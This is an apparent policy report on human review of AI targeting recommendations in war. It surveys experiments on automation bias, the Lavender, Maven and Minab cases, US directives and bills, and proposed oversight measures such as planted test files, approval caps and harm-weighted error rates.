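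However, participants could not look at the symbol again, so they had only a brief memory of it to compare with the robot's opinion. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who changed it at 49. Considering a second opinion when unsure is reasonable, but these participants gave far too much weight to a random one. They were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

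In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian team of Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. Participants played a gunner protecting colleagues and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. They could see for themselves what the person approaching carried, which was a gun in some clips and a phone or camera in others. The researchers added correct labels, incorrect labels or none, in the style of object-recognition software. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right choice.

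If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the clearer footage of one scene imply that participants chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only 29 percent of the time when the person carried a camera. An accurate label could have prevented many of the mistaken shots at the person with the camera, but participants seem to have relied on what they saw in the footage.

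With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of correct labels in that scene was zero, but the margin of error included an increase in the chance of a correct decision from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. The warning alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning and people still followed its advice. The trainees could watch the person on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory.

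### Approving strikes with known civilian costs

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the largest military study, published as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting system. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the replica or human officers.

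*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against drawing too much from a single study, but argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that people will defer to machines.

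The result is strong evidence against that assumption, because the participants were military personnel and the interface was realistic. But comparing two sources cannot show whether people trust either one too much. Suppose only 40 percent of the proposed strikes deserve approval, and participants approve 60 percent when the software recommends them and 70 percent when a human officer does. They would trust the software less than the officer and still approve too many of its strikes. Reluctance to kill many civilians on a program's advice may also be good judgment, and it counts as algorithm aversion only if those strikes were justified.

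According to a reader's summary of the paper's tables, posted under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. This partly supports the Israeli officer B.'s preference for a statistical mechanism over a grieving soldier. But where people make the final decision, the officer reviewing the software's list may also be vengeful.

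Senior US officers express similar caution about AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Non-lethal use, precision, some human control, and international oversight each increased their trust in AI. These answers help predict which systems officers will welcome, but officers may behave differently when they have a long list of targets to review.

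### Time pressure and incentives

Most of the recent experiments that isolate time pressure come from outside the military. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which people searched luggage with and without an automated aid. Their accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high, with the miss rate rising by 9.4 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.0. An analyst who scans an image for a playground or a clinic sign does a similar search, so haste may mostly make the analyst overlook evidence that should stop a strike. The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3 percent with it and 88.3 percent without it.

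*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice. Under time pressure, their average reliance on the advice, measured by how far they moved their own estimates towards the AI's, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants who were more confident in their unaided judgment tended to rely on the AI less, which fits the pattern in Holbrook's study.

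Raising the stakes for military reviewers to counter haste may slow them down without improving how they use advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) compares time pressure with the threat of losing money. Time pressure made participants rely more on the advice and slightly lowered their accuracy. Those who stood to lose money took 40 percent longer over their first decision and 10 percent longer to consider the advice, but they used it less appropriately than people under no special pressure. A quota could do more damage than either, because it rewards approvals whether or not they are correct.

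These effects are in the direction that the earlier worked model assumed, but they are much smaller. In that model, cutting review from an hour to 72 seconds reduced the share of errors caught from 99.8 percent to 11 percent. A few extra minutes may matter much more for reviewing a file of conflicting reports than for searching a bag or a single image. The experiments therefore support the claim that haste weakens review, but they do not establish how much it does so in targeting.

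### Whether explanations reduce errors

The Israeli experiment found that explanations made participants more willing to accept the software's advice. That is an improvement only if they became better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose reviewers approve 60 percent of correct nominations and 20 percent of wrong ones. An explanation that raises the first figure to 80 percent and lowers the second to 10 percent makes review better. One that raises them to 80 and 40 percent doubles the number of wrong targets approved. Both explanations would look like successes in a survey of acceptance.

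The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* says that explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but more thoughtful evaluations are not necessarily more accurate. To test whether explanations improve accuracy, researchers would have to plant wrong nominations and report how often participants approved them with and without an explanation.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of uncrewed vehicle control, reports that participants who were told more about the reasons for a recommendation were better at judging when to follow it and reached correct decisions faster. Telling them how confident the software was did not improve their accuracy. This is good evidence that explanations can reduce errors, at least when they contain facts that a person can check.

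*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reviews earlier experiments and concludes that transparency usually improves how people use automated advice. In some studies, however, it had no benefit, and in one case people became less accurate because they leaned towards agreeing with the machine.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues, in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked participants to find the one hostile ship among six. Participants were faster and more accurate when software highlighted the most likely ship, but adding an explanation of the choice provided little further benefit.

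In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the recommendation from the information behind it. They expected extra information to help most when participants had no recommendation and had to reason for themselves. Participants seemed to scrutinise the information more without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Removing the recommendation to force people to think may therefore make their decisions worse.

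Professionals may also benefit from explanations they do not much like. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, reported that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were easier to explain. But self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence. For the school in Minab, a program could have accurately cited the official database's listing of the building as a naval facility, but that would have made the wrong nomination look better supported. Showing the date of the entry alongside a recent image would have given the reviewer a reason to object.

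### Why the results disagree

The five military studies used different people, tasks and advice, so no single difference can explain all their results. But the evidence participants had besides the advice seems to matter a great deal.

| Participants | Evidence of their own | Response to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | An aircraft with some features hidden | Switched after 16 to 25 percent of AI recommendations, depending on their knowledge of AI |
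| 236 West Point cadets | An aircraft they could check against a guide | Followed about 8 percent of wrong advice |
| 558 students and online participants | Memory of a photograph shown for 0.65 seconds | Gave way in 58 to 67 percent of disagreements |
| 81 Australian trainee officers | Video of the person on the screen | No measurable effect |
| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | An intelligence file | Approved fewer strikes on AI advice than on human advice |

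People followed the machine's advice most when they had only a fading memory of the target, and least when they could see the person or aircraft. The same reviewer might therefore doubt a wrong label on a photograph of a lorry but accept a wrong score for a suspected militant. In this respect, Holbrook's experiment is a closer comparison for software such as Lavender than the Australian one.

Another difference is that participants in the experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook and colleagues gave an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas in the accounts of Lavender and Maven the software's nomination comes first, so the reviewer may never form an independent view. Holbrook's participants often deferred even after they had committed to an answer, so deference could be greater when the advice comes first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that requiring people to deliberate before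 they see the advice, or showing it only on request, might reduce over-trust, but they did not test either.

Advice in the field is usually right, but in the aircraft and drone experiments it was right about half the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Short experiments are poorly suited to testing this because, if an aid is right 90 percent of the time, more than a quarter of people who see 12 cases would never see an error. Researchers use unreliable advice because it produces enough errors to analyze, but it also gives participants more reason to stay alert.

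The length of an experiment matters for the same reason. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. By B.'s account, his colleagues in Gaza checked Lavender's output at first and stopped only later, so an experiment that ended after the first dozen names might have classed them as careful reviewers.

People may also learn the machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which participants worked with an AI that made systematic errors. In the third, those who had used the AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If this happens in targeting, an officer who has spent months with software that treats rescue workers as fighters may start making the same mistake. The officer's approval would then add little protection, even though it would look like an independent check.

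The visibility of civilian harm could explain part of the contrast between the Israeli experiment and the testimony from Gaza. Participants in the experiment were most reluctant to follow AI when the stated collateral damage was high. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, describes military simulations in which people lost trust in an AI whose advice harmed civilians. If the software in Gaza estimated five people in a house where ten were sheltering, the reviewer would have had less reason to hesitate.

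Participants in experiments are also free to reject the system's advice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that a machine-generated list can narrow the choice so far that the reviewer never sees the alternatives, including not striking. Under time limits, approval then becomes a formality. +972 Magazine's sources said the military expected officers to treat such names essentially as orders. If so, an officer who would have rejected a name in the Israeli experiment might have approved it in about 20 seconds in Gaza.

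The experiments and the testimony can therefore both be accurate. Some officers may distrust software and still approve its targets because their commanders expect them to. Similarly, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin attribute errors to senior decisions rather than the operator's automation bias when standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than is warranted. Training the operator would do little to prevent such errors.

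### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the quota, the time per case and the quality of the machine's objective together. It is therefore unclear whether the harms from a bad objective and a hurried reviewer multiply, as they do in the worked model, or only add up.

Researchers could recruit intelligence analysts and officers and give each 100 fictional target files, of which 90 are valid targets and ten are not. Half the participants would have three minutes per file over a five-hour shift. The other half would have one minute per file, with routine map work between files so that both groups end up equally tired. Half of each group would also have to approve at least 85 targets. A reviewer could meet that quota without making any errors, so any extra mistakes would come from the pressure it creates.

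The quality of the objective is harder to vary, because the two versions of the software must be equally accurate. Both could nominate 90 valid targets and ten wrong ones. In one version, the errors would be scattered, such as a blurred lorry or a mistyped address. The other would have been trained on labels that class civil defence workers as fighters, so its ten errors would all be rescue workers with plausible files. Each wrong file would contain a report that contradicts the nomination, and the researchers would record whether the participant opened that report.

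That record would help separate the causes. A participant who read the contradictory report and approved the target anyway probably trusted the software too much. One who had time to open the report but never did may have been complacent, while one who ran out of time needed a shorter list. Another group could review nominations from human analysts with the same errors, to test whether the software made any difference. The researchers should also count the valid targets that participants rejected, since otherwise a participant who rejected every target would get a perfect score.

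The experiment would have to be large. If the share of errors caught typically varies by 20 percentage points from one participant to another, about 125 people would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting that haste alone lowers the share by 10 points. They would need about 500 people for the same chance of detecting that haste lowers it by 10 points more under a quota than without one, and about 2,000 to detect that this difference is itself 10 points larger with the worse objective. The Israeli researchers recruited 2,015 military personnel, so a study of this size is feasible, although taking five hours of each person's time would make it far more expensive than a short survey.

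No simulation can reproduce the grief and anger of a real war, or the knowledge that an approval will kill someone. A military could come closer to real conditions by planting the files in an exercise such as the US Army's Scarlet Dragon, where staff use the real software on practice targets under their own commanders.

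## Law and policy on what to measure and who should check

The law of war does not set a maximum error rate for targeting software or a minimum time for reviewing a target. The legal test is what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information available at the time. If a force planted wrong files in an exercise and its reviewers approved half of them, it would have no legal limit to compare that figure with. Lawyers disagree about whether fast software makes commanders more or less likely to meet the test.

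### Whether speed erodes or supports legal judgment

Dorsey, the Utrecht law professor who commented on al-Rawi's death, makes the critics' case most clearly in her policy note *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025). She argues that militaries were turning legal judgments into numbers before they adopted AI. One example is a cutoff for expected civilian deaths, like the limits Israeli officers described. Software makes such numbers quicker to produce and apply, so commanders may think less about the parts of a decision that have no number. They could then approve strikes that the figures appear to justify but the law forbids.

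Suppose software estimates that a strike on a house will kill four civilians, and the limit is five. An officer who only compares the two numbers will approve the strike without considering whether to delay it. But the duty of precautions also applies, and it might require the officer to wait until morning, when the children leave for school.

Dorsey also rejects the common view that errors in decision-support software matter less than errors in autonomous weapons because a person can correct them. She sees a risk that militaries will let the software select and nominate targets, removing people from the steps where they might have noticed a mistake.

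The critics also make a strong argument about time. How much checking is feasible depends partly on how long a commander has. A crew that sees a missile coming may have one minute, but a headquarters that decides to strike 1,000 fixed buildings on the first day has created its own shortage of time. It would be odd if nominating more targets reduced a force's duty to check them.

Defenders of these tools argue from the same duty. If commanders must do what is feasible to verify a target, software that compares old and new images of every building makes more verification feasible. A commander who has such a tool and doesn't use it may be failing in that duty. Meerveld and colleagues (2023) called their paper *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. Dorsey, who cites it, accepts that the tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

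Officials add that people remain in charge. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, testified to Congress in May that Maven's engineers had worked alongside military staff to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Commanders have always relied on summaries from staff who were sometimes tired or wrong, so relying on software may be just as reasonable if it is at least as dependable.

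This defence's argument about final decisions establishes who is responsible for a strike, but that person may know only what is in an outdated entry. The argument about precautions is much stronger, provided that the force uses the time it saves to take precautions.

Suppose ten staff work ten hours each, and every target takes two hours of clerical work and one hour of checking. They can process 33 targets a day. Software then cuts the clerical work to 15 minutes. If the commander keeps the list at 33, staff can check each target for about two and three-quarter hours. If the commander raises the list to 200, they have 15 minutes to check each one. In this example, whether the software supports the defenders' case or the critics' depends on how many targets the commander asks for.

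Stanley reported four times as many users, eight times as much daily AI data consumption, and faster targeting. All of this could be true of either headquarters. To decide between the two sides, lawyers would need to know how long reviewers spent on each file before and after the software arrived, and what evidence they opened. They would also need to know how often staff delayed, changed or cancelled a strike because of something the software showed them.

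Better records would not settle whether a force should follow a numerical rule if doing so harmed fewer civilians than having commanders weigh each case. A defender of the rule could say that it served the law's purpose, and a critic could reply that the law requires a judgment about the particular strike. But the records would show whether any force actually faces this choice.

### Current US rules

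The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that chooses its own targets, but not software that only recommends targets to an officer, even if that officer has little time to review them.

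The Pentagon was planning to revise the directive in June 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would deal with the risks of using recommendations from decision-support systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Maven became a formal US military programme in March 2026. This makes its place in the Pentagon's plans more secure but does not bring its recommendations under the directive. Vetting by the wider intelligence agencies is still optional under the published doctrine.

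The Pentagon has also cut the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. It had assigned about 200 people to a programme, formalised in 2022, to prevent and investigate civilian harm. Former personnel told ProPublica that around 90 percent of that effort was gone. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the Iran campaign. Under the original plan, such staff would have mapped where civilians lived and updated the no-strike list well before the war.

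Some of these sources lost their jobs, so they may overstate what the teams would have achieved. But one person can update no-strike list entries for far fewer sites than ten people can.

Opponents of the programme argued that the laws of war and targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula doubts that a system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with China, because of the pace and scale of such a war. His doubt is reasonable when it comes to studying every moving target in depth, but it applies less to fixed buildings, which staff can check before a war begins.

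Senator Mark Kelly asked Cooper whether he would reinstate some of the staff if he found an error in the targeting process. "That's a hypothetical," Cooper replied, according to a transcript from the senator's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. He pointed to more than 100 warnings to Iranians about the danger of being used as human shields. Such warnings may persuade people to leave a military site, but pupils have no reason to think they apply to a school that US forces have wrongly listed as a naval building.

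### The September hearing and the bills in Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body with no power to amend or approve bills, held a hearing on military AI and human rights on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor test of the case made by defenders of these systems.

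New rules are most likely to come through the annual defence authorisation act, and both chambers had drafted their AI provisions for it before the hearing. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. Section 1524 of the House version would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check each other's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

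Section 1647 of the Senate version would require that commanders or operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force, intervene, ensure compliance with the law and understand the operational context. The Senate version would also require training in how to question or override AI outputs, and tests in realistic conditions.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the act by 15 October. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include robust safeguards. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting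 and civilian harm. No compromise text seems to have emerged by early December, but Congress typically votes on one in December or January.

An expert, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that a statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise without Congress. But Section 1524 only instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive, so officials would still write most of the detail.

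None of the Senate proposals specifies how much time or independent information a reviewer needs, so an officer with full authority to cancel a strike but only 20 seconds to consider it might satisfy much of the proposed wording. Just Security finds that the proposals also do not address the pace of operations or systematically require assessments of civilian harm from AI.

International talks have a similar gap. Dorsey notes that discussions under the UN convention on conventional weapons have covered only lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. No treaty on decision-support software appears to have followed the September hearing.

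### Error rates weighted by harm

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill sets an unusually specific performance test for autonomous lethal force. The defense secretary could waive a ban on it in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The invented figures below suggest why the same test would be insufficient for target nomination.

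| Per 1,000 nominations | Analysts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Empty buildings wrongly nominated | 46 | 20 |
| Homes of six civilians wrongly nominated | 4 | 10 |
| Error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Civilians in wrongly nominated homes | 24 | 60 |

The software passes the test but endangers two and a half times as many people. An error rate weighted by harm would reveal this. It would also correct the objective for both the model and its users, by giving developers a reason to reduce the deadliest errors first and officers a reason to set a stricter threshold for homes.

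The weighted rate would add almost no delay to a strike, because testers could calculate it beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and so supply some of the data. The supporting evidence is indirect. Pan and colleagues showed that misweighted rewards can cause programs to behave wrongly in simulations, but nobody appears to have published a trial of harm-weighted scores in targeting.

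The force would also have to report the total, since five times as many nominations at the same rate endanger five times as many people. Officers should not use the score to authorise individual strikes, because it would then be another number used in place of a judgment about proportionality.

### Planted false targets

A force that judges reviewers by the number of files they finish gives them no credit for catching errors. Planting known false targets among the real ones would let the force give that credit. Reviewers who skip checks would also learn that they had missed an error, which they seldom find out after a strike.

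Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This suggests the method is practical, though a target file takes longer to judge than a bag. About 100 planted files would measure the catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. If one file in 50 were planted, a headquarters with 500 nominations a day would reach 100 in ten days, and the extra files would take about 2 percent of reviewers' time.

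The main danger of planting fake targets to test reviewers is that someone might fire at one. The software would have to withdraw each fake as soon as the reviewer decided, and it would be safer to start in an exercise. Testers should base the fakes on past mistakes, since reviewers would quickly learn to recognise crude ones.

### Limits on approvals

A cap on how many targets one reviewer may approve per hour would address the organisation's objective by preventing commanders from using all the time saved to lengthen the target list. It would also slow a force more directly than the other remedies, unless the force added reviewers.

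The number of extra people might be modest. Just Security reports that in a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief said xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war. He said the workflows had helped to deploy more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 500 targets a day. If each reviewer worked a ten-hour shift and approved at most four targets an hour, 13 reviewers could handle 500 targets a day. If two people had to review each target separately, the force would need 25.

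Experienced reviewers and lawyers may be scarcer than this arithmetic suggests, and a mobile launcher might leave before a reviewer reaches its file. The rule would need an exception for urgent threats, with a record of each use. Experiments have found that haste weakens review, but they do not identify the right limit. A limit of 40 files a day could also become a target, and a reviewer could leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it.

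### Expiry dates on target data

In target lists, a database match often serves as proof that a site is still military. An expiry date would correct this proxy at the user level, because the software would stop nominating the site after a set period until an analyst had checked it again.

Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike, which is a good argument for a block that only a named officer can lift, with a written reason. But analysts had also reviewed the school without correcting its entry, so re-verification should require a recent image, and the database should record the image's date, not the date someone clicked "confirmed".

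Most of the checking would happen before a war. If a target bank held 10,000 buildings and each check took half an hour, yearly checks would need about three full-time analysts, and quarterly checks about 12. A force could check airfields less often than buildings in growing towns. Entries on the no-strike list should not expire in the same way, because a hospital would then lose its protection whenever nobody had time to check it.

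### Independent sources

In July a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a promising response to errors in a shared record, but the bill should instead require a source that did not contribute to the target's nomination. The official US target database is a non-AI source, and it would have confirmed the error at Minab.

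Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public maps, which would provide that quickly for many buildings. Like an expiry date, this check corrects the objective at the user level. The Minab case is the strongest evidence for such a check.

An enemy could label a barracks as a school on a map that anyone can edit. If a target matches a civilian site on such a map, the strike should therefore pause for a closer look, but the match should not settle the matter. The absence of a match should never count as evidence that a site is military. Maps also would not show families sheltering in someone else's house, and they cannot establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. When the target is a person, an independent source would usually mean a separate human report or intercept, which takes much longer to obtain.

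As another check, a second article in Just Security calls for targeting algorithms to recognise the emblems that the Geneva Conventions protect, and describes this as "an achievable first step". The article acknowledges that humanitarian groups use many other logos and that fighters may misuse the protected emblems. The check would also miss most homes and schools, which display neither these emblems nor humanitarian logos.

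### Findings from past strikes

Damage assessments and civilian harm investigations could help correct both the model's objective and the organisation's. Developers could use the findings to fix labels, and commanders could judge a campaign by the effects of its strikes as well as their number. Without such findings, which were lacking for the strikes on junior targets in Gaza, nobody can tell whether an earlier error rate still holds.

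Congress has proposed part of this. The Senate version would create a repository of failures by autonomous weapons and military AI, and Section 1502 of the House version would create an incident-reporting programme. But a repository of failures could miss deaths that occurred when the software worked as designed. Maven correctly detected the vehicle at Barisha, so the attack on it might never appear in the repository. The reporting rule should cover every strike that used AI and harmed civilians, whether or not the software made an error.

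Reviewing a strike afterward does not delay it, but it does take up analysts and drones that could be finding the next target. A random 5 percent sample of the 13,000 targets in Iran would have meant 650 reviews. Developers would also need data on rejected target nominations, which the Gospel reportedly lacked in 2021.

### Pausing after grave harm

A rule that suspends use of a system after grave harm would change the organisation's objective the most, because past a certain point no number of successful strikes could outweigh the harm. Aviation regulators apply this principle when they ground an aircraft type after a crash. There is no comparable evidence from targeting software, and a broad suspension could do serious harm. If Maven prevents some mistakes, forcing staff back to slower methods might even kill more civilians.

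The pause should therefore cover only strikes that might repeat the error. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on fixed buildings whose entries nobody had recently checked, while still striking launchers that its crews could see. Officials reportedly understood the error within days, so a narrow pause was possible during the campaign.

If a pause began only after the military confirmed that it had caused the harm, commanders would have a reason to delay the investigation. A credible outside report would be a better trigger. Because an enemy could invent such reports to stop an attack, the first pause might last only 48 hours unless investigators found supporting evidence.

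### How forces could game the new measures

Goodhart's law applies to these remedies too. A command judged by its catch rate could reject every doubtful file and let real launchers escape, which is a serious version of the "chilling effect" objection. Testers should therefore also plant some valid targets and count how many the reviewers reject. A command judged by civilian deaths could lower its count by killing fewer civilians or by searching less for the dead.

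That possibility is a reason to separate the people who measure performance from those whose careers depend on the results. An inspector general or an audit agency could choose the planted files, draw the sample of strikes and change the tests without notice. Auditors would also need access to the software. The Brennan Center says the military has difficulty inspecting proprietary targeting algorithms for hidden biases, so the Pentagon would have to secure that access in its contracts. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration has fired inspectors general, so the auditors' independence is also fragile.

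Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports legislative oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions in time as AI improves. A limit of four approvals an hour might be sensible for one generation of software but unnecessarily strict for the next. Before raising the limit, a force could test whether its reviewers still caught the errors in planted files at the faster pace.
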